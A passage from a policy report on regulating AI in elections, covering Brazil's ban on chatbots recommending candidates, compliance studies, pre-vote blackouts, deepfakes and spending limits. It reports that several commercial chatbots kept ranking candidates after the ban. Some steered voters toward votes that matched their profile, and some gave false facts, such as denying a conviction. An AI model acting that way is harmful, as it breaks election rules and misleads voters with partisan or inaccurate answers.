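The best evidence for such a power is that a conversation with a chatbot persuades people more than a television advertisement does, at least when researchers pay them to take part. The conversation is also private, so a rival cannot hear the argument and answer it. But the European Court was concerned with a message that reaches almost everyone at once, whether or not they asked for it. The campaign chatbot in the invented district talks with 40,000 of 500,000 voters, all of whom chose to reply, and each may read something different. It is therefore less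 like television in its synchronicity than a website is.

General-purpose assistants reach more people, but people mostly use them for other purposes. According to Cetic.br's *Usuários de internet que usaram ferramenta de IA generativa, por ferramenta utilizada*, 47% of Brazilian internet users aged 16 and over have used ChatGPT, and 42% have used Meta AI in WhatsApp. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 9.7% of Brazilians, and 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34, treated a chatbot as a source of information.

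A total ban on campaign chatbots would therefore be hard to defend before the European Court of Human Rights today, though that could change if AI assistants became most voters' main source of political news. The British argument about money also applies less well to chatbots. Television advertising is expensive, so banning it takes an advantage away from the rich, but a chatbot may be the only persuasive tool a poor campaign can afford.

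A narrower ban, on providers selling candidates favorable mentions in an assistant's answers, would be easier to defend. As with television, a candidate who bought a mention would be buying access to a channel that voters do not expect to be for sale. Under the ban, candidates could still advertise everywhere else.

### Limits on targeting

A candidate who promised farmers one thing on television and commuters the opposite would soon have been caught, because both groups were watching. Targeting removed that check. *Inteligência artificial e eleições* (2026), by the free speech organization ARTIGO 19, argues that algorithmic microtargeting weakens the traditional controls on public speech by fragmenting messages. Legal limits on targeting are meant to restore the shared audience that broadcasting naturally had.

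The EU's Regulation 2024/900 sets three conditions for using personal data to target political advertisements online. The organization responsible must have collected the data from the person concerned. That person must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent. Even with consent, the targeting may not involve profiling (the automated use of personal data to predict what someone is like) based on sensitive data such as religion, health, ethnic origin or political opinions. A platform must also offer people who refuse consent an equivalent service without political advertisements, and nobody may target people who are more than a year below voting age.

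Brazil is more permissive about sensitive data. Its data protection law classes political opinion as sensitive and normally requires specific, separate consent to use it, even when someone only infers the opinion from ordinary data. The TSE's campaign rules apply the same principle to election advertising. A Brazilian campaign can therefore use political information that supporters have agreed to share, while a European campaign may not use such information to build profiles for online advertising.

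If the EU's conditions applied to the campaign chatbot in the invented district, the consent requirement would matter most. Suppose that 5% of voters agreed to receive political messages chosen with their data, and that a fifth of those replied to the first text. The chatbot would then have 5,000 conversations instead of 40,000, and in the high case it would win 360 votes instead of 2,880. Removing personal data from the conversations would hardly change their effect, because personalization adds so little to persuasion. So a targeting rule restricts a chatbot mainly by reducing the number of people it can contact.

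These rules are harder to apply once a voter replies to a chatbot. Peixoto and Bonat, in *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of electoral influence in digital networks*, describe a shift from microtargeting with behavioral data to what they call generative influence. The EU regulation defines targeting as choosing who receives an advertisement, or excluding people from it. A chatbot that talks about hospitals because the voter has just mentioned one doesn't meet that definition. But if the vendor stores the remark and uses it to pick next week's message, that is much closer to profiling, and people who write to a campaign often reveal their political opinions. A drafter could let the chatbot use what a voter says for the rest of that conversation but require separate consent to keep it.

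Neither set of limits covers a general-purpose assistant that stores its user's political views and tailors its answers to them, because those answers are not advertising. Brazil addressed assistants in a separate rule.

### The text of Brazil's ban

The ban is paragraph 1-C of Article 28 of the TSE's rules on campaign advertising. Even if a user asks, AI companies may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritize candidates or parties, or favor or disfavor anyone, directly or indirectly. The same paragraph bars them from creating sexual images of candidates or writing campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

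The seven judges approved the text unanimously on March 2, 2026. Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted it, told the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral that it would keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their votes.

Several civil society groups had asked for such a rule, and Boselli and colleagues, who work for three of them, explain why. Chatbots invent facts about candidates and may repeat errors that other AI systems have published. Their answers are also private and personalized, so nobody else sees a mistake or notices when the system treats one party worse than another. These are good reasons for accuracy rules and outside tests, but weaker reasons for forbidding a correct and balanced answer because it contains a recommendation.

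Brazilian lawyers have other doubts. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* (2026), the election lawyer Fernando Neisser notes that a TSE resolution may fill in the details of a law but cannot create a new penalty or a new unlawful act. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor, calls AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory" because no statute covers it. João Victor Archegas of ITS Rio, the institute that ran the main study of compliance, thinks companies might have to change how their systems work because they could hardly build a separate model for one election.

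### Did the chatbots comply?

In April, a few weeks after the ban took effect, the news agency AFP asked chatbots to name the best candidates. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked them, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). ChatGPT named Tarcísio de Freitas, who had ruled out running, and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options. Lula came between second and fifth, and Flávio Bolsonaro came last or did not appear. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favor candidates. Google said that Gemini's answers depend on what users ask and do not necessarily reflect the company's views.

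ITS Rio has the only figures from both before and after the ban. For its study, *Boca de IA*, researchers opened a new free account with each of seven products and put each question in a new conversation. They asked whom to vote for, who was the best candidate for president or governor, and who would be best on crime, health or the economy. They counted the answers that ranked or prioritized candidates.

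| Product | March (before the ban) | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

The increase between March and May came entirely from Meta AI, so it is weak evidence that the ban made things worse. Meta AI blocked questions about the election in March, and ITS Rio thinks the change may be due to Meta replacing the underlying model in early April. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. The samples were also small. The May percentages are consistent with 11 answers per product, so a single answer would move a product's score by nine points.

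The July figures come from Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026). By then the researchers were asking about governors in all 27 states, up from five, and chatbots ranked candidates for governor more often (93% of answers) than candidates for president (81%). With the same mix of questions as in May, the July average would have been about 86%. The stated definition of ranking had also broadened to include answers that named only a few candidates without explaining the choice. These figures are good evidence that chatbots kept listing candidates in some order, but they do not show that the ban led to more recommendations.

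The campaign group Eko found advice that plainly broke the rule. Between June 24 and July 1, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI the same 25 questions while posing as a conservative, a progressive and a neutral voter. The newspaper editorial *Alucinação eleitoral* (Diário da Região, 2026) reports that the chatbots usually recommended a vote that matched the profile. Grok told the conservative that voting for Lula made no sense for someone with those views, and suggested Lula to the progressive. The editorial's greater concern was errors. Meta AI denied that former president Jair Bolsonaro had been convicted and jailed. Lopes reports that 24% of Meta AI's answers were partly or wholly wrong, compared with 12% for ChatGPT and Grok and 8% for Gemini.

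On September 2, the TSE's disinformation unit told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when people asked them to recommend a candidate, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters, then pick one* (2026). Three weeks later, *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reported on a study of 1,679 conversations and 18,360 answers, which found that the tools did suggest candidates. Also in September, *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* (Mori, 2026) described research by the institute InternetLab, which found that AI answers were reinforcing distrust of the electoral system, a problem that the ban on recommendations does not address.

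Caparroz reports that by early October, just before the first round, the Fundação Getulio Vargas found assistants avoiding recommendations. Each team asked different questions and counted different things, so the studies cannot show how far the assistants moved toward compliance. Nascimento (2026) had pointed out in August, in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, that Brazil had a ban but no public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. A legislature that wants to know whether its ban works should fix the test questions and the scoring before the ban takes effect.

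ITS Rio has built part of what such a system needs. It collects answers every day about the presidential race and all 27 races for governor, and it shares the archive with researchers on request. But it collects the answers through the companies' developer interfaces, and an app may filter answers differently.

### What counts as ranking

*Boca de IA* counted an answer as a ranking regardless of the criteria the chatbot used. ITS Rio explains that the researchers chose this strict reading because no court had yet interpreted the ban and the meaning of its four verbs (rank, recommend, suggest and prioritize) was unclear. This made the count consistent, but it put very different answers in the same category.

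Claude scored 100% in July even though it declined to give an opinion whenever a user asked for the best candidate. It then described the main candidates, and the researchers counted the description as ranking because it put them in order. Any list puts someone first, so by this standard only a refusal would avoid ranking. The researchers' concern is still reasonable, because a chatbot that names only four of a dozen candidates suggests to voters which ones matter. In May, few of the products mentioned the candidates polling lowest.

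A better measure would grade answers by how much they steer the voter. The examples below come from the Brazilian tests, and the last column shows how a clearer rule could treat each kind of answer.

| Kind of answer | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and points to official sources | DeepSeek on the governor of São Paulo, May | Allow |
| Describes candidates without choosing | Claude on the presidency, July | Allow if it names everyone, in random order |
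| Orders candidates by popularity | Perplexity calling Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest name, May | Allow only if the user asks who is ahead, and with a cited poll |
| Names the best candidate on an issue | Grok praising Ronaldo Caiado's record on violence, May | Forbid |
| Tells the user whom to vote for | Grok to Eko's conservative voter, June or July | Forbid, except through an approved matching tool |

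Perplexity's answer also confused popularity with merit. The user had asked who the best candidate was, not who was winning, but the answer relied partly on Polymarket, a foreign betting site. Brazil had banned trading in election bets a month earlier. An assistant that makes this mistake endorses the leading candidate, even if every number in its answer is correct.

### The case for letting AI give advice

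The main objection to Brazil's ban is that some voters need help choosing candidates. Almost everyone already has an opinion about Lula, but in the same election a voter in the state of São Paulo also had to pick one federal deputy from more than a thousand candidates, too many for any newspaper to profile. An AI assistant could read every candidate's program and find the few who share the voter's views on, say, public transport. This probably counts as suggesting candidates under the ban, even though the voter asked for it and supplied the criteria.

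Europeans have used software for voting advice for decades. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a website run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education since 2002, asks people whether they agree with 38 political statements. Users can give extra weight to the subjects they care about, and the site ranks the parties by how closely their answers to the same statements match the user's. Germans used it more than 20 million times before the 2021 federal election. A 2021 meta-analysis by Munzert and Ramirez-Ruiz found that users of such sites were more likely to vote, although the better-controlled studies found smaller effects.

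Defenders of the ban can answer that a chatbot is much less reliable than the Wahl-O-Mat, which always gives the same result for the same answers and uses a formula anyone can check. A chatbot generates its own account of what the parties stand for. In October 2025, before a Dutch election, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of voters who closely matched particular parties. In 56% of cases, the top recommendation was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, whatever the voter's views. Voters may also miss such mistakes. Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, told AFP that people are likely to assume chatbots are neutral and so read their answers less critically, The Star reports.

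Even a transparent website can treat parties unfairly. Before the 2019 European election, a court in Cologne ordered the Wahl-O-Mat offline because users could compare their views with only eight parties at a time, which put small parties at a disadvantage. The agency settled with Volt, the small party that had sued, and the site was back within days. The court could act that fast because every user could see the same defect on the screen.

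Supporters of the ban also say that voters lose little because an assistant may still explain where candidates stand, but this is true only if companies keep answering such questions. A ban that covers indirect favor and any prioritizing gives companies a reason to refuse every request about candidates, as Meta's image tool was supposed to do. European judges might also find such a ban excessive. Unlike the British ban, which stopped groups from buying access to an audience, Brazil's stops people from getting an answer they asked for, and the Convention protects their right to receive information.

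The law could take a middle course between Brazil's ban and no rule by forbidding an assistant to generate its own candidate recommendations but letting it run a questionnaire like the Wahl-O-Mat inside the conversation. Every candidate could supply their own positions, and a fixed program would use a published formula to match them with the voter's answers. The assistant would only ask the questions and explain the result. Testers could run the same answers through the program twice, and any difference between the results would be a violation.

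## Blackout periods before the vote

A legislature that cannot justify banning a kind of message for a whole campaign may still be able to ban it for a few days. Blackouts are meant to give voters a pause and to stop lies that come too late to answer. These two purposes call for different rules, and a blackout designed for one can work against the other.

### Time to think and time to answer

A blackout meant to give voters time to reflect has to stop everyone's campaigning, because a truthful advertisement interrupts voters as much as a false one. It can be short and start right before the vote.

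A blackout meant to guard against late lies needs to stop only new claims, and it must leave candidates free to respond to old ones. It also has to begin early enough that candidates still have time before the vote to answer a lie told right before it starts.

Slovakia's 48-hour silence period hindered the people it should have protected in the September 2023 parliamentary election. About two days before the vote, a fabricated recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. Both denied it, but the silence period restricted what politicians and news media could say in reply. Šimečka's party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

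### Australia, France and Canada

Australia's broadcast blackout does not cover websites, social media or text messages. On election day in 2016, the Labor Party in Queensland texted voters that the government planned to privatize Medicare, the public health insurance system. The texts showed "Medicare" as the sender. The police found no offense. Parliament later required text messages to identify who had authorized them and made it a crime to impersonate a government body, but it did not change the blackout. Commercial broadcasters have asked for the blackout's repeal because it moves advertising to their online competitors without giving voters a break from it.

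France's blackout is much broader. From the start of the day before the vote, nobody may distribute leaflets, hold a campaign meeting or publish election propaganda by electronic means. Since 2019, the law has also forbidden serial telephone calls urging people to vote for a candidate, "by an automated system or not". Campaign websites may stay up if nobody changes them. A separate article of the electoral code bars candidates from raising a new matter of controversy too late for opponents to reply usefully before the campaign ends. Election judges can annul a close result over a breach.

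The French rules were severely tested in 2017, when hackers released thousands of emails and documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign on the Friday evening before the presidential runoff. Four minutes before the blackout began, the campaign issued a statement saying that the release mixed real documents with fakes. The commission supervising the election asked the media not to publish the contents, and most French outlets complied, though accounts abroad kept spreading them. Macron won with 66% of the vote. The blackout probably helped him by keeping the documents off the evening news, but if the hackers had waited a few more hours, it would also have kept his campaign from responding.

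Canada forbids election advertising only on polling day, and its law exempts internet advertisements that were placed earlier and have not changed since. The exemption made sense for web pages, which people see only if they visit them, but an unchanged social media advertisement bought the day before can reach thousands of new people on polling day. Canada also used to forbid reporting results from the eastern provinces while western polls were open. Parliament repealed that ban in 2014 because social media had made it unenforceable.

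New Zealand bans nearly all campaigning on election day but allows it during the advance voting period, when most people now vote. In 2023, an independent review of its election law recommended applying the lighter advance voting rules, which keep campaigners away from voting places, on election day too.

### What courts have said

American law rules out a general blackout. In 1962 James Mills, the editor of the *Birmingham Post-Herald*, published an editorial on election day urging readers to vote for a new form of city government. Alabama prosecuted him under a law against soliciting votes that day. The state's highest court upheld the law as protection against confusing last-minute charges that nobody could answer. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision and pointed out that the law actually prevented answers, since people could make any accusation until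 midnight and the accused could not reply the next day. The Court has allowed limits on where people campaign, and in 1992 it upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling station.

In *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998), Canada's Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to three, a federal law that banned publishing new opinion polls from the Friday before a Monday election until voting ended. The majority did not accept that giving voters a rest from polls was important enough to limit speech, because voters are mature enough to cope with them. It did accept the aim of protecting voters from an inaccurate poll that nobody had time to check, but thought the law went too far, since it banned good polls along with bad ones and publishers could have disclosed their methods instead. Parliament then wrote a narrower law, which requires that disclosure and bans new polls only on polling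 day.

In *Harper*, the case on spending limits, the same court later upheld the ban on polling-day advertising by outside groups because the ban gave others a chance to respond to misleading advertisements. A drafter in Canada, or in a country with a similar proportionality test, should therefore justify a blackout by the need for time to reply, not the need for calm.

### Little evidence on effects

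There is hardly any direct evidence on whether silence periods change turnout or how people vote. Most countries apply them everywhere at once, so researchers have no comparison group within a country, and countries with and without silence periods differ in many other ways.

The closest good evidence on campaign blackouts comes from a study of exit polls. Until a reform moved their voting day, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the winner. Morton and colleagues (2015), in *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting*, estimated that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. This supports keeping results secret until everyone has voted, but it provides little evidence about the effects of restricting campaigning.

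Research on how quickly persuasion fades gives indirect evidence of what a blackout does. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011) had a Texas governor's campaign buy television advertising at random times and places, and found strong effects that mostly disappeared within about a week. If that is typical, the last days of advertising matter most, and a three-day blackout removes a good part of advertising's effect. The effects of AI conversations seem to last longer. In the *Science* experiments, more than a third of the effect remained after a month, so a short blackout would reduce the effect of a chatbot less than that of a television campaign.

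### Brazil's 72-hour rule

Brasil de Fato's *TSE aprova medida para ampliar combate a fake news* reports that Brazil's Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) introduced a blackout on paid online campaigning ten days before the 2022 runoff. The blackout runs from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The court's 2026 resolution added a longer one for AI. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. The ban also covers unpaid posts and properly labeled content.

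Artigo 19 (2026) presumes that the court was thinking of a case in Buenos Aires. Hours before the city's 2025 legislative election, an AI-generated video showed former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that Silvia Lospennato, a candidate from his own party, had withdrawn, and asking people to vote for a rival, Manuel Adorni. The video appeared too close to the vote for the lie to be answered.

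The wording left two points unclear. The first was when the 72 hours began. Yuge (2026), in *Tribunal Superior Eleitoral aperta regras contra deepfakes e desinformação*, counted back from the opening of the polls, while O Popular (2026) counted back from the end of voting. Brazilian polls are open for nine hours, so a video posted on the Thursday morning before the vote could have been inside the window on the first reading and outside it on the second. A drafter can avoid this by stating the day and hour the blackout begins.

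The other doubt was whether the 72-hour rule added anything. Brazil bans campaign deepfakes all year, and Artigo 19 pointed out that this older ban, read literally, already covered any synthetic image or voice of any person. The TSE settled much of this on September 1, when it declined to punish Flávio Bolsonaro's party, the PL, for an AI video of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Coura's *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (2026) reports that most of the judges held that a deepfake must be realistic and plausible. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) adds that the ban applies only to election propaganda. After the ruling, campaigns could publish labeled, obviously artificial cartoons of a candidate until the 72-hour rule barred new ones at the end of the campaign.

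Some officials made the rule sound broader than it is. A guide from São Paulo's regional electoral court, TRE-SP, described it as a "total block" on AI, without mentioning that it covers only content that shows a candidate or public figure. A campaign that relied on the guide would have stopped using AI even to illustrate a leaflet about bus fares.

The runoff on Sunday, October 25, 2026 shows how the deadlines fitted together. Emerenciano (2026), in *Eleições 2026*, gives the dates for paid promotion, television and print.

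| October 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| Thursday 22 | The ban on new synthetic content began |
| Friday 23, by early morning | Paid promotion online had ended |
| Friday 23, end of the day | Television advertising, debates and newspaper advertisements ended |
| Sunday 25 | Brazilians voted |
| Monday 26 | The ban on new synthetic content ended |

The AI ban started before the means of reply closed, which left time to answer late lies. If someone published a misleading AI video on Wednesday night, its target still had two days to reply on television, and could post an ordinary video, without paying to promote it, until the end of Saturday. The Slovak and Alabama rules got this order wrong.

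### How the rule worked in October

The Lula coalition's case against Meta is the best record of the rule in use. Judge Bellizze's orders of October 15 covered new synthetic content during the banned period. The full court upheld them the next day, six days before that period began (Richter, 2026, *TSE decide manter ordem para Meta garantir isonomia a candidatos*).

According to the summary of its final judgment, the TSE faulted Meta over paid promotion. The summary contains no separate finding on whether synthetic content stayed off the platforms, so the case shows that a court can issue such an order in time, but not that the order worked.

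The resolution requires platforms to remove banned content on their own initiative as well as when a court orders it, so they have to find it themselves, which was probably the hardest part. The institute Democracia em Xeque had studied 1,204 posts from 255 Instagram profiles suspected of using AI to promote Flávio Bolsonaro and attack Lula. Only 155, or 12.9%, had an AI label, according to Meio News' *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta apurar 255 perfis de IA* (2026). Some of the others may not have needed one, but a platform that relied on labels to enforce the blackout would have let most of those posts through.

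### A blackout for each form of AI persuasion

AI-made advertisements are the easiest to cover because each has a publication time, and a platform or station can refuse new ones after the deadline. Drafters must also decide how to treat advertisements already online. Canada's exemption for unchanged material is reasonable for a page that people visit, but an advertisement that a platform is still delivering should count as new each day.

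A campaign chatbot is different because every reply is new. Brazil's rule fits it poorly because it is unclear whether a private text is a publication, or whether a chatbot summarizing a candidate's views is using that candidate's "statements". The French ban on serial calls is a better model because it covers the act of contacting voters. A vendor can stop a chatbot from generating replies at a set hour and answer every later message with the same short notice that the campaign has ended and where to find official voting information.

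A blackout on campaign chatbots would be easy to enforce but would not change many votes. If the chatbot in the hypothetical district spreads its 40,000 conversations evenly over 30 days, a three-day blackout prevents 4,000 of them. Because the effect would have little time to fade, those conversations would have won between 56 votes (if the effect is 1.4 percentage points) and 288 votes (if it is 7.2). A campaign that knew the blackout date could hold most of them earlier in the week. The stronger reason for a blackout is that the chatbot could tell thousands of people something false in private on the last night, and the rival campaign would never see it.

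A blackout on general-purpose assistants would do the most harm. People ask these assistants where to vote, what identification to bring and when the polls close, and they need those answers most in the last three days. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly more adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote than to choose a candidate. Brazil's experience with image requests suggests that a filter for election topics catches some names and misses others, so a provider told to stop discussing candidates might also block questions about polling places.

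A freeze on changes would suit assistants better than silence. During the last week before the vote, a provider could keep answering political questions but could not change the instructions or filters that govern those answers, except to correct an error, and it would have to publish each correction. This would stop a provider from making its assistant favor one candidate at the last moment. The exception matters because a freeze could otherwise prevent a provider from fixing unequal treatment. Meta, for example, had to change its image filter eleven days before the runoff.

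### Early voting

Brazilians vote in person on a single day, so a 72-hour blackout begins before anyone has voted. In many other countries, voting now starts earlier than that. About half of Australians now vote before election day, and more than half of American voters did in 2024.

Suppose early voting in the invented district starts 14 days before election day, all 500,000 voters take part, and early voters cast their ballots at an even pace. If a blackout starts three days before election day, 11 of the 14 days of early voting have already passed.

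| Share who vote early | Ballots in before the window opens | Share of all ballots |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in Brazil | 0 | 0% |
| One third | 131,000 | 26% |
| 55% | 216,000 | 43% |
| 80% | 314,000 | 63% |

Early voting often speeds up toward the end, so these figures may be somewhat high. If half of the early voters in the 55% case waited until the last three days, 137,500 people, or 27.5%, would still have voted before the blackout began.

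The blackout comes too late for those people. Someone who votes on the tenth day before the election can see a fabricated video that morning and cast their ballot before the candidate responds that evening. In the 55% case, the blackout would have to begin more than 11 days before election day to precede 90% of the ballots. A blackout that long would cover much of a short campaign and would be very hard to justify as time for voters to reflect.

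South Korea has a longer blackout period that applies only to deepfakes. Since January 2024, its election law has banned their use in campaigning during the 90 days before an election. The ban covers AI-generated sound, images and video that are hard to tell from reality, even if they are labeled. Before the 90 days begin, campaigns may use such material if they label it. Offenders can receive up to seven years in prison. The period covers all early voting, and candidates can still campaign and answer accusations by other means.

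South Korea's ban on deepfakes before the vote has not kept them out of elections. The National Election Commission recorded 388 violations before the parliamentary election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 around the presidential election of June 2025. Better AI tools and closer monitoring probably both contributed to the increase, so the numbers don't show whether the ban deterred anyone. For three months, the ban also forbids realistic parody even if it tells viewers it is fake, a restriction that American courts would almost certainly reject and European courts would examine closely.

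Where many people vote early, lawmakers worried about last-minute lies should still prefer South Korea's ban on realistic fakes to a short, broad blackout, but with an exemption for labeled parody. A ban on realistic fakes presented as genuine can last for the whole voting period because it doesn't restrict ordinary campaigning. Campaign chatbots could also keep running then if vendors had to give the election authority each day's new factual claims about rivals, so that rivals could respond before most people had voted.

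## Spending limits when persuasion is cheap

Because reaching people costs money, a spending limit restricts how much a campaign can say, whereas a blackout restricts when it can speak. Spending limits worked well for television because airtime was the largest cost of a big campaign. At $50 per thousand views, a campaign with a $100,000 limit can buy at most two million views, or four for each voter in the invented district.

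A chatbot costs almost nothing to run, but finding people who will talk with it is still expensive. So whether a spending limit restrains AI persuasion depends mainly on how a campaign finds its audience.

### British, Canadian and Australian limits

British parties may spend £54,010 for each constituency they contest, according to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?* The limit covers the 365 days before the vote, even if nobody knew then that an election was coming. Candidates and outside groups have separate limits and must count what they pay their staff. Parties do not have to, so a party whose own engineers build a chatbot can leave their salaries out of its total.

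| | Party, nationally | Outside group, nationally | In one district |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About £34 million for all of Great Britain | £586,548 in England, less in the other nations | Candidate: £11,390 plus 8 or 12 pence per voter once the campaign begins; outside group: £17,553 |
| Canada (2025 election) | About C$36 million | C$602,700 | Outside group: C$5,166 |
| Australia (from 2027) | A$90 million | A$11.25 million | Candidate: A$800,000 |

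The British government raised the party limit by 80% in 2023 to make up for inflation since 2000. Parties then spent £94 million on the 2024 general election, a national record. In their *Letter to the Electoral Commission*, cabinet ministers Rayner and Haigh (2026) called the limits on parties and candidates too high and asked for recommendations by July 2027.

Australia's Parliament passed federal caps on election spending in February 2025. They were due to start in July 2026, but the government moved the date to January 1, 2027. The country's electoral commission (AEC, 2026) had recommended the delay because a by-election overlapped with testing of its new disclosure system. The caps will first apply to a general election in 2028.

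Australia's new election spending caps would be a large change for the biggest spenders. The businessman Clive Palmer's company Mineralogy spent more than A$50 million on the 2025 campaign, AAP reports, over four times the new limit for an outside group. Palmer plans to challenge the caps in the High Court. AAP's *Ex-MPs launch court challenge against poll spend caps* reports that two former independent members of Parliament, Zoe Daniel and Rex Patrick, have already done so. They argue that the caps favor the major parties. A party can run general advertising in a district under its national cap, on top of what its candidate spends there, while an independent can spend only A$800,000.

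In mid-2026 the two were still waiting for a hearing, according to AAP (2026). The High Court had ruled against Victoria's law on political donations in April. AUSPUBLAW's *Money, It's a Hit* describes that ruling as a reminder that even carefully drafted laws can entrench the major parties.

### What limits do to elections

The longest record of the effects of spending limits comes from Britain, where a formula has set each candidate's limit since the 1880s. Parliament changed the formula's numbers twelve times between 1885 and 2010, and some of the changes affected rural and urban seats differently. Fouirnaies (2016), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, used those differences and records of more than 58,000 candidates to estimate the limits' effects. Raising a limit by £100,000 in 2018 prices increased average campaign spending by £43,000 and reduced the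 number of candidates by 0.3. The share of money and votes that went to incumbents rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, and the share of candidates with upper-class titles rose by 10 points.

A rise of £100,000 would have been more than two and a half times the average limit over the period, which was £38,000. If the effect is proportional, a rise of £10,000 would give incumbents 1 to 1.5 points. The method also assumes that nothing else affected rural and urban seats differently when Parliament changed the formula, which is hard to guarantee over 125 years.

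The published version of the study, *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2020), extended the data to 2019 and found that campaigns spent the extra money mainly on advertising, and that higher limits mostly hurt Labour candidates. But according to CEPR, a network of economists, the average candidate spent only about a third of the limit in recent elections, down from 75% between 1885 and 1911. Limits cannot restrain candidates who do not reach them, whether or not those candidates use AI.

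Brazil provided a cleaner test when it limited spending in the 2016 mayoral elections. Each town's limit depended on the most that any candidate there had spent in 2012, and it jumped when that amount passed about R$143,000. Towns just below the threshold had a limit of about R$108,000, while towns just above it, which were otherwise much alike, had a limit of about R$134,000. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, found that the stricter limit attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy and relied less on their own money. It also made incumbents less likely to win reelection, but did not significantly improve education or health in the short run.

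Both studies suggest that spending limits help challengers by making it cheaper to compete. Inexpensive chatbots might have some of the same effect without any law, since a candidate with little money can afford one. But that candidate still needs voters' phone numbers and some reason for them to reply, and established parties have more of both.

### Why American and Canadian courts disagree

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld limits on what people give to candidates but struck down limits on what candidates and outside groups spend. The Court reasoned that a spending limit reduces speech because nearly every way of reaching a mass audience costs money. It compared such a limit to letting people drive as far as they like on "a single tank of gasoline". A chatbot can reach many voters for little money, so a government could argue that a spending limit hardly restricts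 a campaign that uses AI. That argument would probably fail, because the Court also rejected equalizing candidates' influence as a reason to limit spending. A limit that barely restricts anyone would also have no clear purpose.

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court voted five to four to extend the right to unlimited independent spending to corporations and unions. But eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules in the same case.

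Until June 30, 2026, federal law still capped what parties could spend in coordination with a candidate, although they could already spend without limit on their own. The caps were between $130,600 and about $4.1 million for a Senate race and up to $130,600 for a House race. The US Supreme Court struck them down by six votes to three in *NRSC v. FEC* (2026). The majority held that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official action, or the appearance of it, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). It thought contribution limits, disclosure and the rules on money earmarked for a candidate were enough to do that. The dissent warned of "untold harm" to the political system, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026).

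From July through September, Republican committees spent about $137 million in coordination with candidates, and Democratic committees spent about $55 million. Kruzel (2026), in *Republicans fly past former spending caps nixed by US Supreme Court*, reports that this was nearly eight times the total for the same months of 2022. The Supreme Court ruling that struck down the caps on this spending was one cause, and cheaper airtime was another. More than two-thirds of the spending came in September, when party committees first got the discounted rates that the FCC had previously reserved for candidates. Under the ruling, an American party can now also build a chatbot and plan its messages with a candidate's campaign at whatever scale it can afford.

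Canada's Supreme Court took the opposite view of fairness in *Harper v. Canada* (2004). Stephen Harper, later prime minister, headed an advocacy group that challenged a law limiting outside groups' spending to C$150,000 nationally and C$3,000 per district. The court upheld the limits six to three, with the majority reasoning that wealthy groups could otherwise dominate the debate and keep voters from hearing other views. The dissenters thought the limits were so low that they nearly silenced citizens, and pointed out that mailing a leaflet to every home in some districts cost more than C$7,500. Today C$3,000 would pay for the computing behind all 40,000 of the campaign chatbot's conversations. This weakens the dissenters' objection, but it also means that a low limit no longer guarantees that wealthy groups can't dominate the debate.

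### The price of 40,000 conversations

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured what it costs to get people talking with a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, which produced 55 conversations. When they then offered participants $1, they got 102 conversations. They also priced conversations with people from Prolific, which recruits paid survey participants. Running the AI model cost about five cents per conversation.

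The last column of the table uses the British candidate limit. With 500,000 voters at the urban rate, the limit would be £51,390, or about $68,000 at $1.33 to the pound.

| How the campaign finds people | Cost per conversation | Cost of 40,000 | Conversations within the British limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| They come without being paid for | $0.05 | $2,000 | 1,360,000 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $95,600 | 28,500 |
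| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $105,600 | 25,800 |
| Meta advertisement alone | $3.68 | $147,200 | 18,500 |

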